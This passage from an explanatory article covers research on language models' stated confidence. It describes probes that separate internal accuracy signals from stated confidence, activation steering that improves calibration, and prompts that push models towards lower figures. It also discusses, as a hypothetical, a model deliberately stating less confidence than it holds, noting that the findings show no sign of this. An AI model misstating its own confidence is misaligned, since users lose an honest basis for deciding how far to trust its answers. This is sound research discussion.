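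A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state. The two probes' weights had a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are perpendicular. The internal features that predict accuracy are therefore almost entirely different from those that predict stated confidence.

This is less striking than it sounds, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular. Perpendicular directions can also carry related information. Miao and Ungar's further tests are more convincing. When they removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy, the confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its predictive power. The most closely related combinations of the two sets of features had a correlation of at most 0.40. So stated confidence seems to depend only weakly on the accuracy signal.

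The similarity between the two directions also changes with the prompt. Miao and Ungar, who used a different method to find the directions, measured a similarity of up to +0.26 when the prompt asked only for confidence and as low as −0.63 when it also asked for a solution.

For each question, they then read off the predicted accuracy and adjusted the activations along the confidence direction to bring the stated figure close to it. On maths problems, ECE fell from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral 7B. Miao and Ungar conclude that the models contain the information needed for calibrated confidence but do not use it when they state a figure.

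The experiments show that the model contains useful information about its accuracy. They don't show that the model uses this information or believes what the probe predicts. The researchers needed records of right and wrong answers to train the probe. Similarly, a student's heart rate might predict an exam result without the student knowing the result.

The findings also give no sign that the models deliberately understate their confidence. If a model subtracted 20 points from its own estimate, the figure it stated would still correlate strongly with that estimate. The weak relationship between the two suggests that the stated figure mostly comes from something else. Miao and Ungar were mainly concerned with overconfidence, and their calibration results don't separate underconfidence from overconfidence. Larger models may also differ.

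#### Instructions to be cautious

Miao and Ungar's prompts show a simpler way for a model's stated confidence to depart from its judgement. To get a wide range of stated confidence, they added different notes to the same questions. Based on a pilot with Qwen2.5 7B, they expected figures of 95% to 100% without a note. One note, meant to produce figures of 30% to 50%, told the model to err towards lower confidence when in doubt. The note contained no information about the question, so any drop it caused came from the instruction.

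ffrench-Constant and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their own results, since stated confidence may partly reflect the prompt or the model's tendency to follow instructions. A developer who tells a model to sound cautious could therefore create underconfidence that looks the same as self-doubt on a reliability diagram.

A model's decisions could help distinguish a low estimate from an understated one. If a model states 60% confidence but regularly answers when told to answer only above 70%, its behaviour suggests a higher estimate than the one it reported, provided its answering rate changes with the threshold.

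### When a low figure is dishonest

Developers' published principles treat understatement as a fault. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (2026) says they should be calibrated and open about their own confidence, and should generally avoid being deliberately vague. OpenAI's first Model Spec (2024), which describes how its models should behave, ranks confident right answers above hedged right ones, and hedged wrong answers above confident wrong ones. It therefore favours hedging only when the answer is likely to be wrong.

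By Anthropic's standard, a model that estimates 80% and states 60% is misrepresenting its confidence, even if it does so to protect the user. A model that sincerely estimates 60% but is right more often than that is honest but poorly calibrated. Research on models' internals doesn't yet show which description fits a typical case of underconfidence. Neither fits very well when a model states a figure that isn't based on any estimate.

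A deliberately low figure needn't mislead anyone if the model labels it as such. Allikivi and colleagues' figures are explicitly lower bounds, and a language model could report "probably 80%, and at least 70%". It could also give an answer about a drug dose an 80% chance of being right and advise the user to check it because a mistake would be dangerous. With both the estimate and the reason for caution, the user can decide how much risk to accept.
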